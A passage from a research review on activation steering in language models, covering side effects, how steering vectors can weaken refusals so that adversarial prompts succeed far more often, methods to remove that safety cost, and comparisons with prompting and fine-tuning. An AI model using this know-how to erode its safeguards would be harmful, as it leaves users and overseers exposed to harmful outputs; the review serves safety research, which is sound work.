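To answer this objection, a study would have to measure statements and actions in separate conversations, using the same vector at the same layers and strength. It would also need random vectors for comparison, and a second task whose actions differ from those used to build or tune the vector. For example, researchers could build a fairness vector from hiring decisions and test it on how an agent divides work between colleagues. The fair choice should sometimes be the larger number and sometimes the smaller, so that a vector that only pushes the model towards large numbers doesn't appear to make it fairer.

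The researchers would have to score the action separately from the explanation, because Sun and Zhang's judge rated cautious moves as forgiving. Asking the model to reason first would not replace separate scoring, since *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) reports that models' stated values still differed from the dialogue they wrote when they reasoned explicitly.

*Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) has tasks suitable for testing whether steering changes what a model does. Its 4,335 tasks run in 394 working software environments, and each sets two values against each other without telling the agent. Psychologists checked an example sequence of actions for each value, and a judge model scores the agent's whole sequence. GPT-5.4's priorities differed clearly between multiple-choice and agent-task versions of the same items. Dong and colleagues changed agents' values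 with written skill files instead of activation steering, but several of the models they tested have open weights, so other researchers could run the same tasks with steering vectors.

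## What else steering changes, including safety

A steering vector that makes a model act as intended may also change behaviour that the developer wanted to leave alone. In the worked example, steering for impartiality also lowered the reading for formality, because the steering vector was not at right angles to the direction used to measure formality. In real models, steering can unintentionally change moral judgement, agreement with users and the refusal of dangerous requests.

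### Why a vector for one trait moves others

Models probably represent far more concepts than an activation has numbers, so concepts have to share numbers. *STR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attributes steering's side effects to this sharing, because changing the numbers that encode one trait also disturbs whatever else depends on them. Some directions have more close neighbours than others, and *Look Before You Steer* (2026) suggests that steering along a crowded direction may strengthen its neighbours too.

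Poorly matched contrast pairs can add side effects because the vector may also encode topic, writing style or length, as *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) points out. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a less obvious case, in which a model judges whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it, and makes most of its mistakes on the contradictions. If a researcher tries to improve its reasoning with a vector built by subtracting its activations on wrong answers from those on correct ones, the vector will mainly push it towards answering "follows". Better-matched pairs can remove errors of this kind, but they can't stop the model from representing two concepts with some of the same activations.

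Side effects matter more in a general assistant than in a narrow application, because almost any shift in behaviour matters to some user and nobody can test for every shift. By contrast, a developer who steers the tone of a tool for writing product descriptions can test the few relevant behaviours and ignore a shift in the model's political opinions. Raj found that settings that passed a chosen set of capability tests could still weaken abilities outside that set, and recommends testing on the kind of input the steered model will receive.

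Unfamiliar input also makes some side effects worse. Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods of controlling a model and found that side effects generally grew with the target effect. When they switched from English prompts to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish ones, the target effect often remained, but the answers became less fluent and less relevant.

Steering a model towards a narrow trait doesn't limit the inputs it receives. For example, a public customer-service bot steered only towards a formal tone still has to handle whatever people type, including attempts to make it misbehave.

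### Side effects across nine areas of behaviour

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) measured the side effects of five steering methods on Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They steered the models towards five goals: less stereotyping, less agreement with toxic statements about groups of people, fewer contradictions of a supplied text, fewer unsupported claims, and fewer refusals of harmful requests. The last goal is deliberately harmful and tests how robust a model's safeguards are.

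For each goal, the researchers also tested the other four areas, plus reasoning, honesty, social behaviour, and moral and political judgement. Social behaviour here means sycophancy, favouring particular brands, claiming human-like traits and prolonging conversations unnecessarily. The tests came from 18 datasets. The measure of unintended change, which Siu and colleagues call entanglement, is

E = √(average of (steered score − original score)²)

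where the average covers every dataset outside the target area. If four datasets changed by 0, 0, −3 and +20 points, E would be 10.1. Squaring gives large changes more weight and treats improvements and harms alike, so E measures how much a model changed and not how much worse it became.

Social behaviour and moral and political judgement shifted most, whatever the steering goal. Entanglement in these areas exceeded 10% on Llama and reached about 5% on the other two models, while entanglement in reasoning stayed below 2% in every case. Some individual changes were much larger. Social behaviour worsened by up to 76%, and steering models to refuse less lowered their scores on everyday moral questions by up to 26%.

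The experiment's design may explain part of the contrast with reasoning. Random variation can only raise E, and it probably affects open-ended answers graded by another model more than multiple-choice reasoning questions. Siu and colleagues also discarded any setting that changed the model's output on ordinary instructions too much, which helps protect reasoning. Herbster and colleagues used much stronger fixed steering, and it lowered exam scores. Still, a developer who checked only reasoning in Siu and colleagues' experiment would have missed most of the changes.

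The side effects in one case were hard to predict from those in another. Steering against hallucination moved political views up to 28% to the left in some cases and up to 25% to the right in others. Side effects could also depend on the method. When the researchers steered Llama to make fewer unsupported claims, one method also reduced contradictions of a supplied text, while the standard method of Panickssery and colleagues increased them.

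Adaptive steering limited the damage in some cases. A gate that steered only on relevant prompts reduced entanglement for refusal with little loss of the intended effect. It worked badly for bias because the test prompts were too similar to ordinary instructions for the gate to distinguish them. Even with the gate, steering Llama to avoid contradicting a supplied text made it more explicitly biased, worse on moral questions and more likely to answer harmful requests.

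Siu and colleagues suggest that the likely cause is superposition, in which concepts share numbers, but their experiments did not test this hypothesis.

### When a bias score improves for the wrong reason

*The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* (Raedler, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared steering against social bias in pretrained and fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in pretrained models, as intended, but in fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to the stereotype.

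An overall bias score can hide this difference. Suppose a model completes 100 sentences, 50 with a stereotype, 30 with its opposite and 20 with something irrelevant. Stereotypes make up 62.5% of the 80 relevant completions. If steering turns all 20 irrelevant completions into opposites of the stereotype, that share falls to 50%, which looks perfectly balanced even though the model still produces 50 stereotypes.

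Raedler and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning confines activations to fewer directions, so that unrelated behaviours overlap more. This would fit the results of Abootorabi and colleagues, whose value vectors matched Schwartz's circle less well after instruction tuning. If so, GPT-2 XL, the pretrained model in which Niranjan and colleagues tried to reduce bias, may have been an easier case than today's fine-tuned models.

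*No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) reports that interventions against one kind of bias often worsened kinds they didn't target, much as steering one value can shift related ones. The study used a single benchmark of stereotypes, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to real use.

### Safeguards that weaken unnoticed

Developers might want to steer a model that refuses harmless requests, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) used five steering methods to try to reduce such refusals in four models of up to 8 billion parameters. To protect the models' safeguards, they included examples of properly refused harmful requests when they built the vectors.

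The evaluation covered three things besides the target. General specificity means the model's fluency, knowledge and mathematical ability stay intact. Control specificity means it still refuses plainly harmful requests. Robust specificity means it still refuses them when they are wrapped in an adversarial prompt designed to get past its safeguards. The table shows scores from 0 to 100 before and after steering with the standard difference of means.

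| Model | Answers harmless requests that sound harmful | Safety on plainly harmful requests | Safety on adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84 → 92 | 97 → 93 | 55 → 27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84 → 94 | 88 → 86 | 60 → 44 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68 → 100 | 95 → 87 | 92 → 77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63 → 81 | 92 → 96 | 60 → 44 |

Needless refusals fell, the general checks mostly showed no significant loss, and safety on plainly harmful requests changed by at most 8 points. But safety on adversarial prompts fell by 15 to 28 points. Across all 20 combinations of method and model, the drop ranged from 5 to 30 points. One method first removes the part of the vector along a direction for genuine refusal. On every model, it reduced safety on adversarial prompts less than the difference of means did, but still by 9 to 25 points.

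The earlier refusal example shows how a model can pass the second check and fail the third. The harmless request that sounded harmful scored 0.4, above the refusal threshold of zero. Suppose a plainly harmful request scores 2.0 and a disguised harmful one scores 0.3. Lowering every score by 0.5 fixes the needless refusal, and the model still refuses the plainly harmful request, which now scores 1.5. But the disguised request now scores −0.2, so the model answers it.

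Goyal and Daumé found some support for this in Qwen's activations, where disguised harmful requests were much closer to harmless requests than plainly harmful ones were. The evidence is a two-dimensional plot of one layer, so it is suggestive at best. Any other method that made a model more likely to answer could have the same problem, and the study didn't compare steering with prompting or ordinary fine-tuning.

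Goyal and Daumé found the same pattern outside refusals. When they steered models to rely on a supplied text instead of their own knowledge, the models passed the usual checks but became easier to mislead with irrelevant text. For example, a model told which team won a championship in 1996 might name that team when asked who won in 1994.

Vectors with no apparent connection to refusal can still weaken safeguards. *Steering Externalities* reports this for vectors meant to improve truthfulness, reasoning or answer format, with attack success rates rising above 80% on standard tests. *The Rogue Scalpel* reports that even steering in a random direction can raise the rate of harmful compliance from 0% to between 1% and 13%.

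### Overlap with refusal

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) looked for a geometric explanation. For each of six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, they estimated the refusal direction from the difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests, then compared it with vectors for other traits.

Depending on the trait, steering raised the success rate of adversarial prompts by up to 57 points or lowered it by up to 50. A trait's meaning didn't always predict its effect on safety. Vectors for sycophancy and openness generally made models less safe, as one might expect, but a vector for willingness to coordinate with other AIs made them safer. A vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction was a much better predictor. In five of the six models, it accounted for at least 85% of the variation in how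 vectors affected safety under one type of attack.

But when Li and colleagues removed the overlap from the vectors, the changes in safety shrank by only about 15% to 25% in those five models. Overlap with this one direction therefore predicts the damage but accounts for only a small part of it. Li and colleagues give two possible reasons: refusal may depend on several directions, and later layers may recreate the part they removed.

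### When the side effect is larger than the intended effect

*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, November 2026) audits a different use of steering vectors, called preventative steering. Developers add a vector for an unwanted trait while they fine-tune a model, and remove it after training. Because the vector already supplies the trait, fine-tuning pushes the weights less towards it. Earlier researchers had recommended the method because it preserved general knowledge, but they hadn't tested its effect on refusals.

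Tang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on data that teaches hallucination, while adding a hallucination vector at strengths from 0 to 3. Raising the strength from 0 to 3 cut the success rate of harmful requests on one benchmark from 61% to 22% on Llama 3.1 8B, from 72% to 4% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 91% to 6% on Qwen2.5-14B. The models' hallucination scores, which started above 96 out of 100, fell only to 95, 77 and 70 respectively. Most of the change in refusals came at strengths that hardly affected hallucination.

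This side effect made the models safer, but the hallucination vector may not control refusal directly. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data seems to have weakened refusals, and the vector may have prevented some of that weakening. Hallucination scores near 100 could also hide a reduction in the trait if it was initially stronger than the scale can measure.

Results were less favourable on a different set of unsafe requests, where the fully steered Qwen models still complied with roughly 25% to 43%. Steering against sycophancy had smaller and inconsistent effects. On Qwen2.5-14B, compliance rose from 42% to 59% on one test, while the score for harmful answers on another fell from 67% to 61%. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so some of the small differences may be noise. Knowledge and coherence barely changed throughout, so measuring only those would have missed the shifts in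 refusal.

### Removing the part that costs safety

Two of the researchers who studied overlap with refusal found a better remedy than removing the known refusal direction. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, argue that most of the safety cost comes from a part of the vector that contributes little to the intended effect. They learn a direction r, of length 1, and remove the part of the steering vector v that lies along it:

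v* = v − (v · r)r

An optimiser searches for the r that best restores refusals of harmful requests, under two constraints. The model's answers on the target trait must stay close to those it gives under the original vector, and the model must not start refusing harmless requests more often.

Li and Kasneci tested vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness under seven conditions, one with plain harmful requests and six with attacks. The table gives the average success rate of harmful requests, with the worst case in brackets.

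| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% (43.5%) | 9.0% (20.6%) | 1.5% (4.7%) |
| Original vector | 35.0% (63.5%) | 26.8% (59.5%) | 12.5% (51.2%) |
| Known refusal direction removed | 33.6% (61.4%) | 18.8% (35.9%) | 10.8% (51.4%) |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% (29.5%) | 7.5% (20.3%) | 2.3% (8.3%) |

On average, removing the learned direction from the steering vectors eliminated almost all of the added risk, including under three kinds of attack not used in the optimisation. The cleaned vectors had on average 105% of the original steering effect on Qwen2.5-7B, 113% on Llama and 88% on Qwen2.5-14B. Refusals of harmless but borderline requests rose by at most about 4 points compared with the original vectors. This is strong evidence that steering does not always have to weaken safeguards.

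The method may do more than remove something harmful. On both Qwen models, the cleaned vectors made attacks less successful than with no steering, so what remained of the vector must have strengthened refusal. On Qwen2.5-7B, this happened whether the researchers added the cleaned vector or subtracted it. A simple push along one refusal direction would have opposite effects in the two cases, so the mechanism must be more complicated.

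The separation also depends on the constraints. In a test with the corrigibility vector on Llama, dropping both constraints raised needless refusals by 50 points and reversed the intended steering effect. Li and Kasneci conclude that the harmful part can be separated from the useful part, though the two are closely entangled. Their main tests covered only three traits, which they chose because models respond well to them. They also defined safety as refusing harmful requests, so cleaning a vector this way may not reduce the shifts in social behaviour and political views that Siu and colleagues found.

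Instead of changing the vector, Yu and colleagues replaced a component of the steered layer with one trained to keep refusals stable under steering. On safety tests not used in training, the success rate of harmful requests under a trained corrigibility vector fell from 42% to 14% on Gemma 3 4B and from 35% to 13% on Gemma 3 12B. They tested only one target trait, and their method is less simple than ordinary steering because it requires training a new component.

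### Forecasting side effects before steering

Developers could also try to predict side effects and test for the likely ones. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) studied how predictable these effects are. They first measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others. The behaviours ranged from concision and thoroughness to detecting harmful intent. They could reliably steer 47 to 52 of them on each of three models, Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-7B. A judge scored the answers for all 67 behaviours on a scale from 1 to 4.

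Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The typical significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points across the usable range of strengths, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. One pattern, in which answers became more elaborate or more terse, accounted for about 64% of the variation, so controlling for it would remove many side effects at once. But roughly half of the significant effects remained largely unchanged when the researchers removed this pattern.

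The side effects between two values often differed depending on which one was steered. On Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. The cosine between two vectors is the same in either order, so it can't predict such cases. Measures based on similarity explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

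Ong and colleagues predict the effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j with

M = (W vᵢ) · rⱼ

where vᵢ is the steering vector for i. The matrix W estimates how a change at the steered layer will look a few layers later, and rⱼ holds the weights of a linear probe that detects j there. The researchers learn W and the probes from ordinary text, without steering the model.

When steering and detection use different vectors, steering towards A can affect B differently from how steering towards B affects A. Suppose W leaves vectors unchanged, the steering vectors are (1, 0) for A and (0, 1) for B, and the probes are (1, −0.5) for A and (0.5, 1) for B. Steering towards A then changes B by 0.5, while steering towards B changes A by −0.5. The cosine between the two steering vectors is 0, which would suggest no side effect.

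For the 10% of side effects that the method predicted to be largest, it correctly predicted whether the behaviour would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. The rank correlation between predicted and measured side effects was 0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.79 to 0.91 between repeated measurements. These results cover only the 37 to 46 behaviours per model that the probes could detect well.

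The method is useful for deciding what to test first, but not for declaring a vector safe. It gets the direction wrong in roughly a quarter to a third of its strongest predictions, and it doesn't reliably predict the size of effects. Knowing which behaviours are generally sensitive to steering worked better for finding the largest effects, but requires measurements from steered models. The scores also depend on AI judges, and human ratings reproduced the main judge's ordering for only four of 15 prominent behaviours.

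Ong and colleagues also found no positive correlation between a vector's cosine with the refusal direction and its effect on refusals, which seems to conflict with the strong relationship that Li and colleagues reported. However, Li and colleagues counted successful attacks, while Ong and colleagues scored refusal on a mixture of ordinary and borderline requests. Until someone tests both measures on the same models, a developer shouldn't take a low cosine with the refusal direction as evidence that a vector is safe.

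Forecasting is more useful for a narrow application than for a general one. A developer with ten behaviours to protect can use the predictions to choose which to test most carefully. For a general assistant, the list of behaviours would have to be far longer than 67, and the method can't predict changes in a behaviour that has no probe.

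## How steering compares with prompting and fine-tuning

A steering vector is the wrong tool if a one-sentence instruction works better, even if the vector produces the behaviour a developer wants with tolerable side effects. An instruction is most likely to work better for narrow targets, because anyone who can describe a trait well enough to write contrast pairs for it can usually just ask the model for it.

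### Prompting came first on AxBench

The usual reference point is AxBench, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues published in January 2025. They compared prompting, fine-tuning and several steering methods on two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) illustrates the task with the concept of baseball. The model receives an ordinary instruction, such as "Write a poem", and has to work baseball into its answer. For prompting, another language model writes an introduction telling the model that it must always incorporate baseball. For steering, the model receives only the instruction, and the vector has to make it include baseball.

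A judge model gives each answer separate scores from 0 to 2 for the concept, the instruction and fluency, and the overall score is their harmonic mean. Yang and colleagues later used the same scheme. If the concept is baseball and the instruction is to write a poem, a fluent poem that brings in baseball clumsily might get 1, 2 and 2, for an overall score of 3 / (1 + ½ + ½) = 1.5. An otherwise perfect poem that leaves out baseball gets 0 overall.

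Prompting beat every other method, fine-tuning came second, and the existing steering methods trailed both. Sparse autoencoder features were not competitive. The difference of means was good at detecting whether a text contained a concept, but it was not strong at steering. Wu and colleagues' own method, ReFT-r1, trains a single direction per concept and was competitive at both detection and steering.

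Jørgensen and Hansen remark that prompting can seem an unfair baseline, since developers trained these models to follow instructions. That objection is fair if the goal is to learn what a model's internal directions represent. It matters less to a developer choosing a tool, because the model already has that training.

A better reason not to apply the ranking directly to values is that a fixed vector pushes the model at every word, which suits impartiality or a formal tone better than a topic such as baseball. A poem needs baseball in only a few places, while impartiality should run through the whole answer. But the evidence on values doesn't reverse the ranking. In Poole and Jahanbakhsh's comparison, a targeted prompt matched users' value profiles somewhat better than steering did and harmed reasoning less.

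### Later results on the same benchmark

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that Wu and colleagues underestimated sparse autoencoders by relying on poor feature labels, which language models had written. Jørgensen and Hansen instead used posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users tag their own posts. They counted how often each feature in Gemma 2 9B was active in each post and matched it to the tag that best fit this pattern. They then kept up to 50 of the best matches that also passed a test of how strongly the feature affects the model's output. Steering with these features came close to the LoRA score from the original benchmark but still scored below prompting.

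Besides changing the labels, Jørgensen and Hansen chose a separate steering strength for each feature, whereas Wu and colleagues had used one strength for all features. They also steered only towards concepts for which they had found a well-matched feature, and they compared the result with a LoRA score that Wu and colleagues had obtained on other concepts. A developer usually starts with a concept, and there may be no good feature for it. The result therefore shows that some features steer well, which the original benchmark had put in doubt, but not that a sparse autoencoder can replace LoRA for any concept a developer chooses.

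*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reports the strongest challenge to prompting's lead. Its method builds on the fact that prompts also change activations. When a model runs on the same text with and without an instruction, the difference in activations at each token is a steering vector that exactly reproduces the instruction's effect there. The researchers trained a simpler model of these differences on cases where prompting had worked. It uses a single direction and estimates how strongly to apply it at each token from the activation.

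Suppose an instruction to be formal shifts the activations of three tokens by (4, 0), (0.5, 0) and (1.5, 0). The best fixed vector is their average, (2, 0), which is half the shift the instruction gives the first token and four times the shift it gives the second. Varying the strength by token corrects both errors. The researchers found that popular steering methods did not reproduce the effects of prompts faithfully, and that varying the strength by token improved them. Their method compared favourably with prompting on AxBench and on steering towards personas, and outperformed other steering methods, especially among answers that stayed coherent.

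The method did less well on IFEval, which tests instructions whose fulfilment a program can check, such as a minimum word count, and prompting remained stronger there. A complex instruction can shift the activations of different tokens in different directions, such as (3, 0) for one token and (0, 3) for another, and no multiple of a single vector matches both. This limit matters for general alignment, which involves conditions and exceptions more often than strengthening a single quality. Because the method learns from successful prompts, its results are evidence that steering can replace an instruction, but only weak evidence that it can achieve something an instruction can't.

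### A poor vector or a poor method

Steering can score poorly because of the form of the intervention or because of the estimator, and researchers often confuse the two. The form is the operation applied to the activation, such as adding αv at every token. The estimator is the procedure that finds v, such as taking the difference of means or using gradient descent to adjust v step by step until the model produces the wanted answers. Both of these estimators give a vector that the researcher adds in the same way, so if the difference-of-means vector fails and the gradient-descent vector succeeds, the low score came from the estimator.

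The difference of means could give a poor steering vector if it includes differences that don't affect the model's output. Suppose the texts that show a trait differ from the others by 2 in the first number of their activations and by 1 in the second, but only the second number influences what the model writes. The first might reflect the length of the examples. The difference of means is (2, 1), while gradient descent could find (0, 1). Both raise the second number by 1, but (2, 1) has length 2.24 and disturbs the activation more than twice as much. It is still an excellent detector, because the first number helps to tell the two groups of texts apart. A similar effect could explain why the difference of means did better at detection than at steering on AxBench.

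Hewitt cites *Distinguishing Forms from Estimators*, among other work, to support his preference for vectors found by gradient descent. The results described earlier are mixed, since trained vectors did much better in the nine-behaviour comparison but did worse than the difference of means on Schwartz values. Gradient descent optimises a vector for a particular objective and set of examples, so it can do badly if either is a poor match for the behaviour the developer wants.

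Directions that steer a model better can be worse at detecting the concept they steer. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* reports that directions learned by fine-tuning, either with LoRA or with a method called ReFT that trains small changes to activations, steered well but detected concepts only slightly better than random directions. Directions taken from labelled examples worked for both steering and detection. A developer who wants to steer a model and also monitor it may therefore prefer a vector that steers slightly less well.

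Some steering vectors can be taken directly from a model's neurons instead of being estimated. Each neuron in a feed-forward layer adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activation, so it acts as a steering vector that switches on and off according to context. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by what activates them and what they contribute to the output, using either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search. In open-weight models, these vectors steered behaviour about as well as trained methods.

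Steering with a single neuron removes the need for contrast pairs, though someone still has to name the target before searching for its neuron. The choice of direction may also matter less than the amount of work on better estimators suggests. In the contextual steering experiments, one neuron per layer was enough for several tasks when the steering strength could vary, although directions taken from examples generally did better.

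Better estimates don't remove the limit set by the form, because a fixed vector still gives every input the same push.

### Steering as a form of adaptation

Ostermann and colleagues argue that steering should be classed with fine-tuning and prompting as a way of adapting a model, and not only as a tool for studying how models work. There is mathematical support for this view. *Why Steering Works* (2026) describes weight changes and steering as two ways of changing a model's activations that differ only in how they generate the change. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) likewise treat both within one framework in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*.

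LoRA shows how close the two can be. A layer with weights W turns an input x into Wx. In its smallest version, LoRA adds the term

(a · x)v

where a and v are both trained vectors. The added term always points along v, and its strength depends on the input. Contextual steering adds (c · h + b)v, which has almost the same shape. The main difference is that contextual steering takes v from labelled examples and trains only the strength, while LoRA trains the direction too. Ordinary fixed steering is what remains when c is zero. So "steering or fine-tuning?" is partly a question of how much of the change to learn from examples, and how much to fix beforehand.

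Ostermann and colleagues compare the methods on eight criteria. The table gives their ratings for prompting and for two kinds of steering. "Good" means that published work commonly demonstrates the property under standard settings. "Mixed" means that the evidence conflicts, that there is too little of it, or that results depend heavily on the task.

| Criterion | What it requires | Prompting | Difference of means | Vectors found by optimisation |
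|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Stable behaviour across repeated trials and similar inputs | Mixed | Good | Good |
| Generalization | Works in settings absent from training | Mixed | Mixed | Good |
| Specificity | Little spillover into other behaviour | Mixed | Good | Good |
| Compute efficiency | Low cost to set up and run | Good | Good | Mixed |
| Data efficiency | Works with few or noisy examples | Good | Good | Mixed |
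| Composability | Combines with other adaptations predictably | Good | Mixed | Mixed |
| Usability | Easy to apply and evaluate | Good | Mixed | Mixed |
| Reversibility | Easy to undo or adjust | Good | Good | Good |

They describe full fine-tuning as reliable on its target tasks and able to generalize within the range of its training data. They also say it is expensive, needs a lot of data, and tends to cause forgetting and unintended changes in behaviour.

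Two of the ratings for the difference of means look generous. Braun found that it pushed about a third of inputs the wrong way, which seems inconsistent with a good rating for reliability. The specificity rating depends on what counts as spillover. Ostermann and colleagues say a highly specific method causes little or no loss of general ability, and by that definition several of the vectors that weakened safeguards against adversarial prompts would count as highly specific. The mixed rating for composability is consistent with the trouble other researchers had adding vectors together. The ratings also leave out how well each method achieves its target, and Ostermann and colleagues warn that methods with similar ratings can differ substantially in accuracy.

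Steering has done well against fine-tuning on accuracy when examples are scarce. In the tests described earlier, which used ten example answers per task, contextual steering matched or beat both LoRA and ReFT. The comparison favoured steering in two ways. The researchers restricted all the methods to their smallest version to keep the comparison even, but developers normally give LoRA more capacity. Steering also used 50 to 200 further prompts per task, labelled for whether the concept was present, to find its directions. A developer might well have such labels, because they are much cheaper than written answers, but the fine-tuning methods did not use them.

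*Activation Steering vs. Finetuning* (Adila and Cooper, 2025) reports that ReFT can match LoRA while training 15 to 65 times fewer parameters. ReFT learns its changes by gradient descent, so this result supports intervening on activations, but not computing the steering vector as a difference of means.

### Where steering has an advantage

The clearest advantage of steering over prompting is that users can't edit the steering vector, whereas they can contradict an instruction by adding text to the prompt. With Jin and colleagues' method, the model kept expressing a value even when the prompt told it to violate that value. This protection is limited because the user's words still affect the activation to which the developer adds the vector. If they shift the activation far enough in the opposite direction, a vector of fixed size won't offset the shift.

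In a long conversation, later text may weaken the effect of an instruction given at the start, whereas steering acts on each new token. Herbster and colleagues' tests show that steering can last through conversations of five and ten turns, but they do not show that a well-written instruction would have lost its effect in that time.

Steering could also plausibly be used to switch between many settings, for instance when each user of a product has different priorities. A steering vector at one layer of a typical 7-billion-parameter model has 4,096 numbers. *On representation steering* puts the extra computation at about 0.0002%, whether the context is 512 or 16,384 tokens long. A LoRA add-on with a common rank of 8 needs 16 times as much memory at the same layer, but 65,536 numbers is still negligible beside 7 billion. The ability to adjust the strength for each user without retraining is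 therefore a better reason to choose steering over LoRA than savings in storage or computation.

Needing little data is an advantage over fine-tuning only. A prompt needs no examples at all.

### What steering costs

Customers of AI companies generally can't access a model's activations, so in practice they may have to choose between prompting a leading closed model and steering an open one that is some months behind. AxBench and the later studies compare methods on the same model, so they don't measure the capability lost by using the open model instead.

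The other main source of extra work in steering is tuning its strength. Jørgensen and Hansen tried 20 strengths for each feature, with 20 instructions at each strength, so a judge had to rate 400 answers per feature. For prompting, they generated 20 answers per concept and had no strength to choose. Searching for a separate strength at every layer would take far more compute, since the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of layers. Researchers usually use the same strength at every layer instead, and even the result of an exhaustive search may not suit new prompts, according to the work on contextual steering. Learning the strength from example answers is much faster than a grid search, but the developer has to supply the answers.

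A developer also has to repeat much of this work for each new model. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues tested three related techniques, including function vectors, on up to 36 models from 14 families, with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters. Earlier studies had each used only a handful of models. The results varied substantially between models. None of the three techniques is the standard recipe with contrast pairs, but Raj's finding that the best layer differs between model families also suggests that steering has to be adjusted for each model. Prompts can need rewording for a new model too, but anyone can reword a prompt and see the result immediately.

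### Steering alongside a prompt

Steering and prompting can work together. A developer might give an instruction in the prompt and use a vector to strengthen its effect. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) built vectors for this purpose in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*. They subtracted a model's activations on inputs without an instruction from its activations on the same kind of input with one, and used the difference to make models follow constraints such as an output format more closely.

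Adding a vector seems to help more when the model follows the prompt poorly. Adding steering to Poole and Jahanbakhsh's targeted prompt improved the match with users' values on Llama, but hardly at all on Qwen, where the prompt alone had worked much better. Mittal and colleagues got their only statistically significant gain over a prompt on Phi, the one model whose compliance the prompt had not improved. This pattern is tentative because so few models were tested. If it holds, vectors are most useful as a supplement for models that follow instructions poorly, and will become less useful as models get better at following them.

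Gurgurov and colleagues' jointly trained contextual steering outperformed prompting, so steering isn't always limited to a supporting role. But their method needs training examples of every combination of traits, which makes it closer to fine-tuning than to the five-minute steering recipe.

Steering can also be useful without outperforming prompting when the threat is in the text the model reads. Herbster and colleagues steered models whose system prompt instructed them to lie, and Russinovich steered agents that were reading web pages with planted commands. Adding another instruction in such cases gives the model two conflicting texts, and it may follow either one, while a steering vector acts directly on the activations. The relevant comparisons for this kind of defence are fine-tuning the model to resist such text and filtering the text before the model reads it, not prompting on AxBench.
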